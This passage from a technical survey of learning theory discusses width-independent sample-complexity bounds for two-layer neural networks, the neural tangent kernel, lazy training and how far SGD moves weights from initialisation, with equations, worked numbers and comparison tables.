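The construction uses orthogonal inputs and equal, positive output weights. To label a chosen subset of the inputs 1, it gives every neuron a weight of +t or −t, with random sign, along each input in the subset. Every neuron outputs zero on inputs outside the subset. On an input inside it, about half the neurons output t and the others output zero, because the ReLU discards negative values. The network's output is therefore about b√m · t/2. With a linear activation, those other neurons would output −t and cancel the first half. The random signs keep the spectral norm small because the neurons' weight vectors point in nearly unrelated directions. The Frobenius norm is much larger because it depends on the sum of the squared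 weights, which the signs don't affect.

Limiting the Frobenius norm does work. If σ is L-Lipschitz with σ(0) = 0 and the Frobenius norm of W is at most B, Vardi and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most ε once

n ≥ c · (bBL)² (1 + ln³ n)/ε².

The logarithm is of the sample size, so width does not appear in the bound. The proof uses the same network that undermined the neuron-by-neuron argument. For a given draw of signs, each neuron has a maximum correlation with the signs per unit length of its weight vector. The total correlation is at most bB times the largest of these maximums, which is what a single neuron could achieve with the entire budget. When the centre is zero, every neuron can compute the same set of functions, so the largest maximum is the same for a million neurons as for one.

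The lower bound for the spectral norm depends on the activation having a kink. For very smooth activations, whose Taylor series converges fast enough, Vardi and colleagues show that limiting the spectral norm gives a sample size independent of width. However, that sample size can grow quickly as the limit is raised. For the error function, a smooth S-shaped activation, with b = 1 and ε = 0.1, their formula requires about 940 examples if the spectral norm is at most 1, 1.5 million if it is at most 2, and 75 billion if it is at most 3.

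Vardi and colleagues also studied the Frobenius norm when the number of input coordinates d is fixed. Up to logarithms, ReLU networks can shatter at least the smaller of md and (bB/ε)√d points, provided this minimum is larger than a constant times d. This lower bound grows with the width m only while the network is narrow, and then levels off. They left open whether fixing d reduces the number of examples needed below their upper bound.

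None of these bounds is small for the networks described earlier, because standard Gaussian initialisation already gives a Frobenius norm of about √(md). *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) proves that limiting the path norm of a ReLU network gives a sample size independent of width. But switching to the path norm does not help if it is still measured from zero, because the path norm of the initial network is also about √(md).

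### Moving the centre to W₀

Vardi and colleagues left distance from initialisation as an open problem. This case is harder because each of the m neurons starts from a different point and so can reach a different set of functions. The best of these m sets can fit the random signs better than a typical one does. The largest of m random quantities often grows like √(ln m), which is why several of the bounds below contain logarithms of the width.

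Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, solved the problem up to such logarithms. Suppose σ is L-Lipschitz and acts on each neuron separately, the total displacement is at most B, the output weights have length at most b and the inputs have length at most 1. Then a sample size of order

L²b² (B² + ‖W₀‖²)/ε²

is enough, up to logarithmic factors that include the width.

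Their method uses the approximate description length of a class, which *Approximate Description Length, Covering Numbers, and VC Dimension* (2022) informally defines as the number of bits needed to describe its functions randomly and approximately. A sender who knows the trained network transmits a random message to a receiver who knows only W₀. From the message, the receiver builds a function whose value at every example is right on average, with a variance of at most 1. If short messages suffice, the class behaves like a small finite class, and the gap is of order √(bits/n), up to logarithms. They introduced the method in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (2019), but their results there did not cover the ReLU.

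The method suits the Frobenius ball because the length of the message about each neuron depends only on how far that neuron has moved. The length is proportional to the square of that distance, so neurons that haven't moved add nothing to the total. Each message also produces an error whose variance is proportional to the square of the neuron's output weight. Over all the neurons, the lengths add up to order B² and the variances to order b², however the movement is distributed among them. Combining the m separate messages into one adds a factor of log m.

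A randomly rounded weight vector that is right on average gives the wrong average after passing through the activation σ. Daniely and Granot correct this by choosing the precision at random. The sender usually transmits a coarse approximation, but with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and so on it transmits the difference between two successively finer ones, scaled up to make up for being sent rarely. The errors cancel on average, and the long messages are rare enough to keep the expected length short.

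For a standard Gaussian start, the spectral norm of W₀ is about √m + √d, which is 60 at width 1,000 and 1,028 at width 1,000,000. If the output weights can vary freely, the ‖W₀‖² term therefore makes the required sample size grow in proportion to width. The term disappears if the output signs stay fixed, because the receiver then already knows the starting function.

Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, removed the logarithm of the width for smooth activations. They require σ to be L-Lipschitz with σ(0) = 0, and its slope to be μ-Lipschitz, so that the slope cannot jump. For b = 1, inputs of length at most 1 and B at least 2, the complexity is at most ε once n reaches

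(1 + L‖W₀‖ + (μ + L) · B · (1 + ‖W₀‖))²/ε²,

up to factors logarithmic in n, B and L. The width and the input dimension do not appear.

However, ‖W₀‖ multiplies B in this formula, so the sample size is independent of width only if the spectral norm of the starting weights stays bounded as the network widens. If the starting weights are standard Gaussian, the norm grows without limit. If they have variance 1/m instead, it is about 1 + √(d/m), which is close to 1 for very wide networks. The theorem also excludes the ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero. Smoothing the ReLU doesn't solve this, because μ grows without limit as the smoothed version approaches the ReLU. Magen and Shamir left open whether their result extends to all Lipschitz activations.

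### Activations that mix the neurons

All these upper bounds for displacement from W₀ assume that σ acts on each neuron separately. Some functions used in practice, such as the maximum over several neurons, do not. Daniely and Granot show that without this assumption, the sample size needed can grow in proportion to the width. For any d of at least 20 and any width from d up to order eᵈ, they construct a 32-Lipschitz function of the whole hidden layer for which the class shatters a number of points proportional to the width. This happens even though the total displacement is at most √(2d) and the output weights have length at most 1, limits that don't grow with width. With a separate activation for each neuron, a sample size of order d would be enough, up to logarithmic factors.

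Magen and Shamir found that, for such functions, the choice of centre determines whether the sample size needed can be independent of width. Suppose the network computes g(Wx), where g is any fixed L-Lipschitz function of all m hidden values. With the centre at zero, the sample size needed is exponential in (LB/ε)², up to logarithms in the exponent, and does not depend on width. With a centre other than zero, no finite sample size works for every width. For any number n and any ε up to 1/4, they construct a network of width 2n, with n + 1 input coordinates and a 1-Lipschitz g. This network can shatter n points using weight matrices within a distance of 1 from a W₀ whose spectral norm is only 2√2 · ε.

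In this construction, the starting weights turn the i-th input into a code for the number i. The displacement adds a code for the entire list of n labels, and the fixed function g looks up the i-th label in the list. In an ordinary two-layer network with fixed output weights, subtracting the starting function removes the effect of W₀ on the complexity. Subtraction cannot remove it here, because g uses the starting values to choose which label to read from the displacement.

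If the loss is a convex, L-Lipschitz function of Wx, SGD can solve the problem even when uniform convergence fails. The loss is then also convex in W, so a standard theorem shows that one pass of SGD over n examples finds weights in the Frobenius ball of radius B whose expected loss is, on average, within BL/√n of the best in the ball. For B = 2 and L = 1, getting within 0.1 of the best takes 400 examples at any width. Yet with a suitable convex loss and a width exponential in n, the same ball can shatter n points. So for any sample size, there are a width and a data distribution such that, for every sample, some weights in the ball have a training loss far from their expected loss.

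The example shows that a ball around W₀ can be too rich for uniform convergence even when learning within it is easy. It does not contradict the bounds for ordinary two-layer networks, because it uses a linear predictor with many outputs and a loss that combines them all.

### The path norm of the displacement

The bounds of Daniely and Granot and of Magen and Shamir multiply the length of the output-weight vector by the total displacement. This ignores which output weight belongs to which moving neuron. Lei and Xie instead use the path norm of the displacement,

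κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ,₀‖,

where vⱼ is the output weight of neuron j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ is never larger than the product of ‖v‖ and the total displacement.

The path norm can be much smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms. Suppose the output weights are ±1/√m, so that ‖v‖ = 1, and only one neuron moves, by a distance B. The product is then B, but the path norm is B/√m. With B = 2 and 10,000 neurons, the product is 2 and the path norm is 0.02. The path norm reflects the change in the function, because moving one neuron by 2 changes the output by at most 0.02 on inputs of length 1.

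Lei and Xie's main theorem applies to any Lipschitz activation. For a 1-Lipschitz σ and one output, the complexity of a class of networks around W₀ is at most

(b/n) · √(Σⱼ Σᵢ σ(wⱼ,₀ · xᵢ)²) + (κ/n) · [ (2 + √5) · √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) + c_m · √‖Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ‖ ],

where κ is now the largest path norm in the class and c_m grows like √(ln m). The part before the plus sign is the cost of letting the output weights vary from zero, and it disappears when they are fixed. The rest comes from the movement of the hidden weights.

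The proof bounds that movement by splitting the neurons according to how far each has moved. The threshold is κ/(b√m), which for b = 1 is at most B/√m, the radius of the per-neuron ball. Neurons that have moved less than the threshold can be treated one at a time, much as in the per-neuron ball. This gives the term with √5, which does not depend on width.

For each neuron that has moved further, multiplying and dividing by the distance moved turns its contribution into |vⱼ| times that distance, times its correlation with the random signs per unit of distance. Because κ bounds the sum of |vⱼ| times distance over the neurons, their total contribution is at most κ times the largest correlation per unit of distance for any neuron, however that sum is divided among them.

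The remaining step is to bound that largest value, but the contraction lemma doesn't apply directly because the distance in the denominator varies with the weights. Lei and Xie therefore divide the region outside the threshold into shells, each with an outer radius twice its inner radius. Within a shell, replacing the distance by the inner radius changes the ratio by a factor of at most 2 and fixes the denominator, so the contraction lemma applies. The threshold stops the shells from continuing inwards forever. When κ equals bB, 6 shells are enough at width 1,000 and 11 at width 1,000,000.

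Each neuron has its own set of functions in each shell, and the proof also needs the negative of each function. This gives 12,000 sets at width 1,000 and 22 million at width 1,000,000. The √(ln m) arises because the largest correlation over all these sets exceeds the largest average for any one set by an amount proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of sets.

The bound grows slowly with width. From width 1,000 to width 1,000,000, c_m rises from 9.2 to 12.0, and it multiplies only the last term, √‖Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ‖, which measures how far the inputs line up in one direction. In the worst case, where all the inputs have length 1 and point the same way, the bound with fixed output weights rises from 13.5κ/√n to 16.3κ/√n. If the inputs are spread evenly over 784 dimensions, the last term is 28 times smaller and the whole bound rises by about 2%. For κ = 2 and 60,000 examples,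 the worst-case values at the two widths are 0.11 and 0.13, compared with 0.26 and 8.2 for B√(m/n). Lei and Xie's bound has larger constants, so it is worse than B√(m/n) below a width of roughly 150.

The path norm does not improve the rate for the plain Frobenius ball, because the ball contains networks in which all the neurons move equally, and for these the path norm κ equals the product of the Frobenius norms. Lei and Xie improve the rate by also capping κ. They prove the bound for a class with a given cap, then extend it to all networks at once, each with its own path norm, which loosens the bound logarithmically. In the example with one moving neuron, the movement term shrinks by a factor of 100, ignoring logarithms. If the movement is spread evenly, the path norm does not improve on the Frobenius norm. In Lei and Xie's experiments, though, the path norm of the displacement was far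 smaller than the path norm measured from zero.

They also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output. Let r₀ be the length of the shortest starting weight vector. If B is at least r₀, the complexity of the Frobenius ball is at least

(B − r₀) · b · √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) / (4√2 · n) + (b/(2√2 · n)) · √(Σⱼ Σᵢ σ(wⱼ,₀ · xᵢ)²).

The proof of the part with B − r₀ sets every output weight to zero except that of the neuron with the shortest starting vector, which receives the full weight b. Moving this neuron by at most B can give it any weight vector of length up to B − r₀. The class therefore contains all single ReLU neurons with weight vectors up to that length, and the complexity of this set is at least half that of the corresponding linear functions.

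Lei and Xie call the lower bound "tight up to a constant factor" in their abstract and list of contributions, but when introducing the theorem they claim tightness only up to a logarithmic factor. The theorems support the weaker claim, since only the upper bound contains √(ln m). The constants also differ a lot. Even if r₀ is negligible and the output weights' own term is left out, the worst-case upper bound is 76 times the lower bound at width 1,000 and 92 times at width 1,000,000.

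The lower bound also depends on a condition on r₀, which Lei and Xie consider mild because it concerns only the shortest starting vector. But with a standard Gaussian start and d = 784, even the shortest of a million starting vectors is probably longer than 24, so the lower bound does not apply to a ball with B = 2. The bound also requires adjustable output weights, because its proof switches off all the neurons but one.

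### Independent of width or logarithmic in width

A bound that is logarithmic in width still grows without limit as the network widens, so it cannot cover infinite width. At practical widths, however, it differs little from a bound that is independent of width. When the width m rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, a factor of √m in the complexity multiplies the sample size needed by 1,000. The cubed logarithmic factor in Daniely and Granot's theorem multiplies it by at most 8, and Lei and Xie's worst-case factor by about 1.5.

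For the ReLU, the bounds described here do not depend on width if the weights stay in the per-neuron ball or in a ball centred at zero. For the Frobenius ball around W₀, the bounds still depend logarithmically on width.

The table shows how each bound on the generalisation gap depends on the width m. The limit on the norm is fixed, the output weights have total length 1, and the spectral norm of the starting weights does not grow with m.

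| Work | What is limited | Centre | Activation | Dependence on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | Movement of each neuron, at most B/√m | W₀ | ReLU (proof extends to any Lipschitz) | None |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | (1,2)-norm | W₀ | Lipschitz | Logarithmic, and the norm can be √m times the Frobenius norm |
| Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) | Frobenius norm | W₀ | ReLU | √m, as a factor |
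| Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) | Frobenius norm | W₀ | ReLU | √m, as an added term |
| Vardi and colleagues | Spectral norm | Zero | Kinked at zero, such as ReLU | At least √m |
| Vardi and colleagues | Spectral norm | Zero | Very smooth | None |
| Vardi and colleagues | Frobenius norm | Zero | Lipschitz | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Path norm | Zero | ReLU | None |
| Daniely and Granot | Frobenius norm | W₀ | Lipschitz | Logarithmic |
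| Magen and Shamir | Frobenius norm | W₀ | Lipschitz and smooth | None |
| Lei and Xie | Path norm | W₀ | Lipschitz | Logarithmic |

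## What does the neural tangent kernel contribute?

The Frobenius ball is hard to analyse because the network's output is not linear in its hidden weights. Close to W₀, however, the output of a wide network is nearly linear in those weights, and the complexity bound for linear functions does not depend on the width m. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) comes from this linear approximation. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and called it central to describing how neural networks generalise. It is central to some results about wide networks, but the width-free bound for the per-neuron ball doesn't use it.

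### The network as a linear function of its weights

The first-order expansion of the network around W₀, its linearisation, is

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ,₀ · x) (wⱼ − wⱼ,₀) · x,

where f₀ is the starting function and σ′ is the slope of the activation. The slopes keep their starting values, so f_lin is linear in the weights. It is still not linear in the input, because the slopes depend on x.

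The sum is the inner product of the displacement W − W₀ with the gradient of the output at W₀, which we can write as g(x). Row j of g(x) is aⱼσ′(wⱼ,₀ · x)x/√m. A 1-Lipschitz activation has a slope between −1 and 1, so

‖g(x)‖² = (1/m) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ,₀ · x)² ‖x‖² ≤ (1/m) · m · 1 = 1.

The gradient therefore has length at most 1 at every width. For a ReLU network and an input of length 1, the gradient's length is about 0.71, because about half of the neurons are active.

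The complexity of the linearised class follows quickly. The starting function averages to zero, as it did for the per-neuron ball, which leaves

n·R(F_lin) = average over s of [ max over W in the ball of (W − W₀) · Σᵢ sᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

The rest of the proof is the same as the last step for the per-neuron ball, with the gradients g(xᵢ) in place of the inputs xᵢ. The gradients also have length at most 1, so the maximum is at most B√n on average, and R(F_lin) ≤ B/√n.

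This holds for the whole Frobenius ball, without a factor of √m or a logarithm of the width. The derivation does not treat the neurons separately, so the result is the same whether one neuron has moved or all of them have.

### What the approximation leaves out

The bound is useful only if the network is close to its linearisation. Suppose the slope of the activation changes at a rate of at most β. (For tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, β is about 0.77.) When a neuron's input moves from s to r, a straight line with the starting slope misses the new output by at most β(r − s)²/2. Adding up the neurons gives

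|f(x) − f_lin(x)| ≤ (1/√m) Σⱼ (β/2) ‖wⱼ − wⱼ,₀‖² ≤ βB²/(2√m).

In *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky (2021) proves this inequality for every input of length at most 1 and any W₀, random or not. The errors depend on the squared movements, which sum to at most B² however many neurons there are, and the output multiplies each error by 1/√m.

If every function in a class changes by at most some amount on every input, the complexity of the class changes by at most the same amount. For the original network, then,

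R(F) ≤ B/√n + βB²/(2√m).

With B = 2, β = 1 and 10,000 neurons, the remainder is 0.02. With 60,000 examples, the whole bound falls as width grows, from 0.071 at width 1,000 to 0.028 at width 10,000 and 0.010 at width 1,000,000. Lei and Xie's worst-case values for the same movement were 0.11 at width 1,000 and 0.13 at width 1,000,000, although their theorem also covers activations with kinks.

The remainder does not shrink as the number of examples grows, so the bound can only meet the tolerance ε above a certain width. For L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the remainder alone adds 4/√m to the bound on the generalisation gap, so the width m must exceed 1,600. Above that width, the required sample size falls as the width grows, from about 8,460 at width 10,000 to about 3,300 at width 1,000,000, and approaches the 3,044 examples required for the per-neuron ball at every width.

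Narrower networks can use the cruder bound B√(m/n) instead. That bound rises with width while the new one falls, and they cross at a width of roughly βB√n/2. Taking the smaller of the two at each width gives

R(F) ≤ B/√n + B·√(βB/2)/n^(1/4) at every width.

In the example, about 2.9 million training examples are then enough at any width. For smooth activations and fixed output signs, this sample size for the Frobenius ball contains no logarithm of the width and does not depend on the size of W₀, but it is of order 1/ε⁴ rather than 1/ε².

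### ReLU neurons that switch on or off

The slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite β exists and the argument above fails. But a ReLU neuron is linear on either side of zero. If its pre-activation wⱼ · x has the same sign after training as before, the linearisation is exact for that neuron. Only neurons that switch on or off contribute to the remainder.

In the per-neuron ball, a neuron's pre-activation on an input of length 1 changes by at most B/√m, so the neuron can switch only if its starting pre-activation was within B/√m of zero. The starting pre-activation is standard Gaussian, so it falls in that range with probability at most 0.8B/√m. With B = 2 and 10,000 neurons, the range is ±0.02 and about 160 neurons can switch.

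When a neuron switches, its error is at most the distance it has moved. Averaged over the draw of W₀, the remainder is therefore at most

(1/√m) · (0.8B/√m · m) · (B/√m) = 0.8B²/√m,

or 0.032 in the example. The number of neurons near zero varies from draw to draw. By a lemma of Telgarsky's, with probability at least 0.99 no more than 352 of the 10,000 neurons can switch on a given input, and the remainder is then at most 0.07.

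For this ball, however, linearisation helps little. The direct argument already gave B/√n for the ReLU at every width, with no remainder. The linearised class has a smaller complexity, about 0.71B/√n, but with B = 2 and 60,000 examples, this reduction exceeds the average remainder only when the network has more than about 1.8 million neurons.

The Frobenius ball is where a ReLU network would need the help, and there the remainder is much larger. A few neurons may now move a long way, and the displacement can concentrate on the neurons closest to zero. Telgarsky picks a distance r and counts two groups: neurons that started within r of switching, of which there are about rm, and neurons that moved further than r, of which there are at most B²/r². Choosing r to balance these numbers shows that at most about m^(2/3) neurons can switch, up to factors that depend on B and δ. For a given input,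 with probability at least 1 − δ, the remainder is then at most

(2B^(4/3) + B·ln(1/δ)^(1/4)) / m^(1/6).

With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 1.7 at width 10,000 and 0.8 at width 1,000,000. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. A better proof could improve the constants but not the power of m, because a displacement that moves pre-activations from just below zero to above it does produce an error of order m^(−1/6). Linearisation is therefore a poor way to bound the complexity of the Frobenius ball for the ReLU, and at these widths it does far worse than Lei and Xie's direct bound.

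*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) still uses a version of the switching argument, for networks with many layers. It shows that few neurons switch between active and inactive when the weights stay near their starting values.

### From gradients to a kernel

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The NTK is the inner product of the network's gradients at those inputs. For the two-layer network with only its hidden weights trainable, it is

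K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′) = (x · x′) · (1/m) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ,₀ · x) σ′(wⱼ,₀ · x′).

For the ReLU, each product of slopes is 1 if the neuron is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. The kernel is therefore the inner product of the inputs times the fraction of neurons that are active on both.

The kernel describes how learning one example affects the prediction on another. A small gradient step that raises the output at x′ moves the weights along g(x′), which changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′). If K(x, x′) is zero, training on x′ has no immediate effect on the output at x.

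As m grows, the kernel becomes fixed in two respects. The first concerns its random starting value. Because it is an average over m independent neurons, it settles down as the law of large numbers predicts. For the ReLU and inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ, the limit is

K(x, x′) = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π).

The expected kernel is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.17 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for orthogonal ones. At width 10,000, random variation in W₀ typically moves the kernel by no more than 0.005. The factor 1/√m in the network turns the kernel's sum over neurons into an average.

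The kernel could still change during training because the gradients depend on the current weights. For a smooth activation, each gradient changes by at most βB/√m anywhere in the Frobenius ball, so the kernel changes by at most 2βB/√m. This bound is 0.04 for B = 2, β = 1 and m = 10,000 neurons. For the ReLU, only neurons that switch on or off can alter the kernel. In the per-neuron ball, these neurons make up at most about 1.6B/√m of all neurons for any pair of inputs, or 3.2% in the same example.

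Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for fully connected networks of any depth, as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. In that limit, the starting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the random weights. It stays constant over any finite training time if the activation has a bounded second derivative and the total size of the training signal stays bounded, as it does for the squared loss. Because the theorem covers only the infinite-width limit, it does not specify how wide a given network must be.

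### When training becomes kernel regression

A constant kernel makes training easy to solve. Consider gradient descent on the average squared loss with very small steps, so that training is effectively continuous. The output at any input x then changes at the rate

−(2/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Each training example pulls the prediction at x according to its current error and its similarity to x. In an ordinary network K changes as the weights move. If it is constant, this is a linear differential equation, and Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, gives the solution at every time. When the matrix of kernel values between training examples is invertible, the prediction ends at

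f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the numbers cᵢ make the network fit every training label exactly. Apart from the starting function f₀, this is kernel regression, a much older method that needs no neural network. Sutherland points out that a symmetric start can remove f₀. One way is to pair each neuron with a copy that has the same hidden weights and the opposite output sign, so that their outputs cancel.

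*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the generalisation of a sufficiently wide network can be studied through the corresponding kernel estimator, and kernel estimators are far better understood.

How wide is sufficient depends on the theorem, and it can be enormous. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output signs and the squared loss. They showed that the kernel matrix on the training examples stays within order 1/√m of its starting value throughout training. They also proved that the training error falls exponentially once the width is of order

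n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, which is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and dividing by λ₀⁴δ³ makes the threshold even larger. Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected a finer analysis to lower the power of n.

### Lazy training and the scale of the output

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, object to the explanation that wide networks behave like kernels because their weights hardly move. They argue that whether the weights hardly move depends on how one measures movement. Each weight changes by an amount of order 1/√m, but the total displacement does not shrink as the width m grows. The gradient of the two-layer network has length at most 1, so changing the output on any example by 1 requires a total displacement of at least 1,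 whatever the width.

Their explanation is that the network becomes closer to linear in its weights as it widens. A model's kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its weights, and the model's departure from linearity depends on its second derivatives. In the two-layer network with a smooth activation, the matrix of second derivatives has a spectral norm of order 1/√m, while the gradient's length stays of order 1. Within a ball of any fixed radius, the departure from linearity therefore vanishes as m grows. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* extends this result to feedforward networks with almost any pattern of connections. It also shows that a few neurons with very few inputs do not prevent the transition to linearity, whereas Liu, Zhu and Belkin show that a whole narrow layer generally does.

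Whether training stays in such a ball is a separate question, and the answer depends on the scale of the model's output. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines training as lazy if its path stays close to that of the linearised model until training ends. The paper shows that multiplying the output of almost any smooth model by a large factor α can make its training lazy, provided the output starts at or near zero.

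The two-layer network shows why. Multiplying its output by α also multiplies its gradient by α, so changing the output by about 1 now takes a displacement of only about 1/α. The remainder over that distance is

α · β(1/α)²/(2√m) = β/(2α√m).

With β = 1, this is 0.005 for 10,000 neurons with α = 1, for 100 neurons with α = 10, and for a single neuron with α = 100, so a network does not have to be wide to be lazy.

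A wide network doesn't have to be lazy either. If we replace the factor 1/√m in front of the network with 1/m, so that α = 1/√m, the remainder is β/2 at every width. The distance the weights must move then grows like √m, so in a wide enough network they leave any ball of fixed radius around their starting point. Chizat and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a more general criterion. For a two-layer network with a factor c in front of the sum and a suitable random start, they give a bound of order 1/√m + 1/(mc) on the expected departure from laziness. This bound goes to zero as m grows if c = 1/√m, but not if c = 1/m.

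Liu, Zhu and Belkin argue that rescaling does not explain the constant kernel in Jacot and colleagues' setting, where the starting output is not close to zero and is not multiplied by a large factor. They are right that small second derivatives keep the kernel constant there, but this is compatible with the rescaling account. With a factor of 1/m, the network still becomes linear in every ball of fixed radius. Training is not lazy in that case, because the weights have to move outside any such ball.

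Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training is desirable. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a network with three hidden neurons, using 100-dimensional inputs. Wide networks generalised poorly when their output was scaled by 1/√m, but with 1/m the test error stayed fairly close to zero. On CIFAR10, they trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers both normally and with the output multiplied by ten million. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

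| Network | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet, normal | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The lazy networks have almost no generalisation gap. They do badly on new images because they also do badly on the training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a poorly conditioned linearised model, where gradient descent makes very slow progress in some directions. The normal networks beat their lazy versions by 28 and 34 percentage points, which is a reason not to use the kernel to explain why practical networks work.

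### Two claims that are easy to merge

People who credit the NTK with explaining generalisation may mean that the class of functions computed by networks within a limited distance of W₀ has a complexity that does not grow with width. They may instead mean that gradient descent on a wide network produces nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK.

The complexity claim can hold even when the kernel-regression claim fails. Suppose we pass the network's output through tanh. Since tanh is 1-Lipschitz, the complexity of the per-neuron ball is still at most B/√n by the contraction lemma. But the new kernel at an input is the old one multiplied by the squared slope of tanh at the current pre-tanh output. If training moves that output from 0 to 1, the squared slope falls from 1 to 0.18, however wide the network is. Liu, Zhu and Belkin use non-linear outputs of this kind to show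 that a constant kernel is not a general property of wide networks.

Kernel regression can also describe training accurately when the complexity bound is useless. Take n orthogonal inputs of length 1, give them random labels of ±1, and train an extremely wide ReLU network whose output starts at zero. Kernel regression fits all the labels. The kernel matrix has 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the weights must move a distance B = √(2n). B/√n is then 1.41 for every n, which makes the bound on the gap vacuous, as it should be for random labels. Being in the kernel regime therefore doesn't guarantee generalisation by itself, and any guarantee has to come from how far the weights need to move.

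Bounding the generalisation gap requires only the complexity claim, and the bound holds for any training method whose final weights lie in the ball. This remains true if we use the linearisation to sharpen the bound for the Frobenius ball, because doing so requires no assumption about the path of training.

The kernel-regression claim is needed for stronger conclusions: that one can compute the trained network's predictions without training it, that its expected loss equals that of a kernel estimator, and that two very wide networks with different random initial weights will agree on new inputs once each network's initial function is subtracted. It also implies that the sample size needed stops depending on width, because the kernel estimator has no width. But this holds only above a threshold width, which may grow with the number of examples.

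A proof that training reaches a low loss does not require the kernel to stay constant. Du and colleagues need only the weaker condition that the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, and Liu, Zhu and Belkin construct wide networks that gradient descent provably fits even though their kernels change substantially. Ji and Telgarsky use the limiting kernel to measure how well the classes separate, and the width they require grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of the logarithm) in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

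The CIFAR10 results are therefore evidence against the claim that practical networks behave like kernel regression. They do not contradict the complexity bound, because a network can depart from its linearisation and still be inside a ball with a modest B. The bound would become irrelevant if training moved the weights too far from W₀.

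## Does SGD stay inside the ball?

For short training, SGD stays inside the per-neuron ball at every width, and the proof takes a few lines. Long training needs a more careful argument, which so far works only for sufficiently wide networks.

### A radius from the training time alone

The gradient of the output with respect to neuron j's weights is aⱼσ′(wⱼ · x)x/√m, and its length is at most 1/√m. If the training loss is L-Lipschitz, the gradient of the loss is at most L times as long. One SGD step of size η therefore moves each neuron by at most ηL/√m, and the whole weight matrix by at most ηL. After T steps, no neuron has moved further than LηT/√m, so the network lies in the per-neuron ball with

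B = LηT.

Call τ = ηT the training time. (If the step size varies, τ is the sum of the step sizes.) Putting B = Lτ into the earlier bound for the ball gives a complete theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network that SGD passes through up to time τ satisfies

gap ≤ 2L²τ/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The result does not depend on the width m and requires no minimum width. The proof does not use the linearisation, so it covers the ReLU. The order of the examples and the number of passes over them don't matter, because only the total τ enters the proof. Since the bound covers the whole ball, the user may stop at whichever step looks best.

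If L = 1 and the training time τ is 2, then B = 2, and the 3,044 examples calculated earlier are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. A training time of 2 could be 200 steps of size 0.01 or 2,000 steps of size 0.001.

Only the slope of the training loss limits how far SGD moves the weights, so one can train with the unbounded logistic loss and apply the generalisation bound to the ramp loss.

Averaging the gradient over a batch leaves the bound on B unchanged. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, can lengthen the path. With a fraction of 0.9, steps can grow to ten times their normal size, so B is at most 10LηT.

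Weight decay is harder to handle because it also pulls every neuron towards zero, by an amount that does not shrink with width. T steps of weight decay multiply W₀ by a factor known before training, so the ball can be centred on the shrunken W₀, which is still independent of the data, and its radius is no larger than before.

### Where this argument runs out

A short training time limits how well the network can fit the data. With τ = 2 and L = 1, the output of a wide ReLU network can change by at most about 1. If the output starts at 0, the logistic loss cannot fall below 0.31. Reducing the loss to 0.01 requires an output of about 4.6, and therefore a training time of at least 9.2. With B = 9.2, the bound requires about 39,700 examples.

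This is still independent of width, but the bound may not shrink with more examples if the training time has to grow with the sample size. Analyses of SGD often use a step size of 1/√n and one pass over the data, so that T = n and τ = √n. Then B = L√n, and B/√n equals L for every n. For L = 1, the bound on the gap is always at least 2, so it is vacuous.

The weak point is the assumption that all T steps point in the same direction and have the maximum length. Steps on different examples partly cancel, and many losses flatten out as the network fits the data, which shortens the steps. Accounting for both effects requires some information about the loss.

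### A sharper radius when the loss is convex

Suppose for now that the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights. Let W* be a comparator, meaning a fixed set of weights with low loss. The proof tracks only the distance between SGD's weights and W*, so SGD doesn't have to reach W*.

Write ℓₜ(W) for the loss on the example used at step t, and gₜ for its gradient at Wₜ. Expanding the square after one step gives

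‖Wₜ₊₁ − W*‖² = ‖Wₜ − W*‖² − 2η gₜ · (Wₜ − W*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

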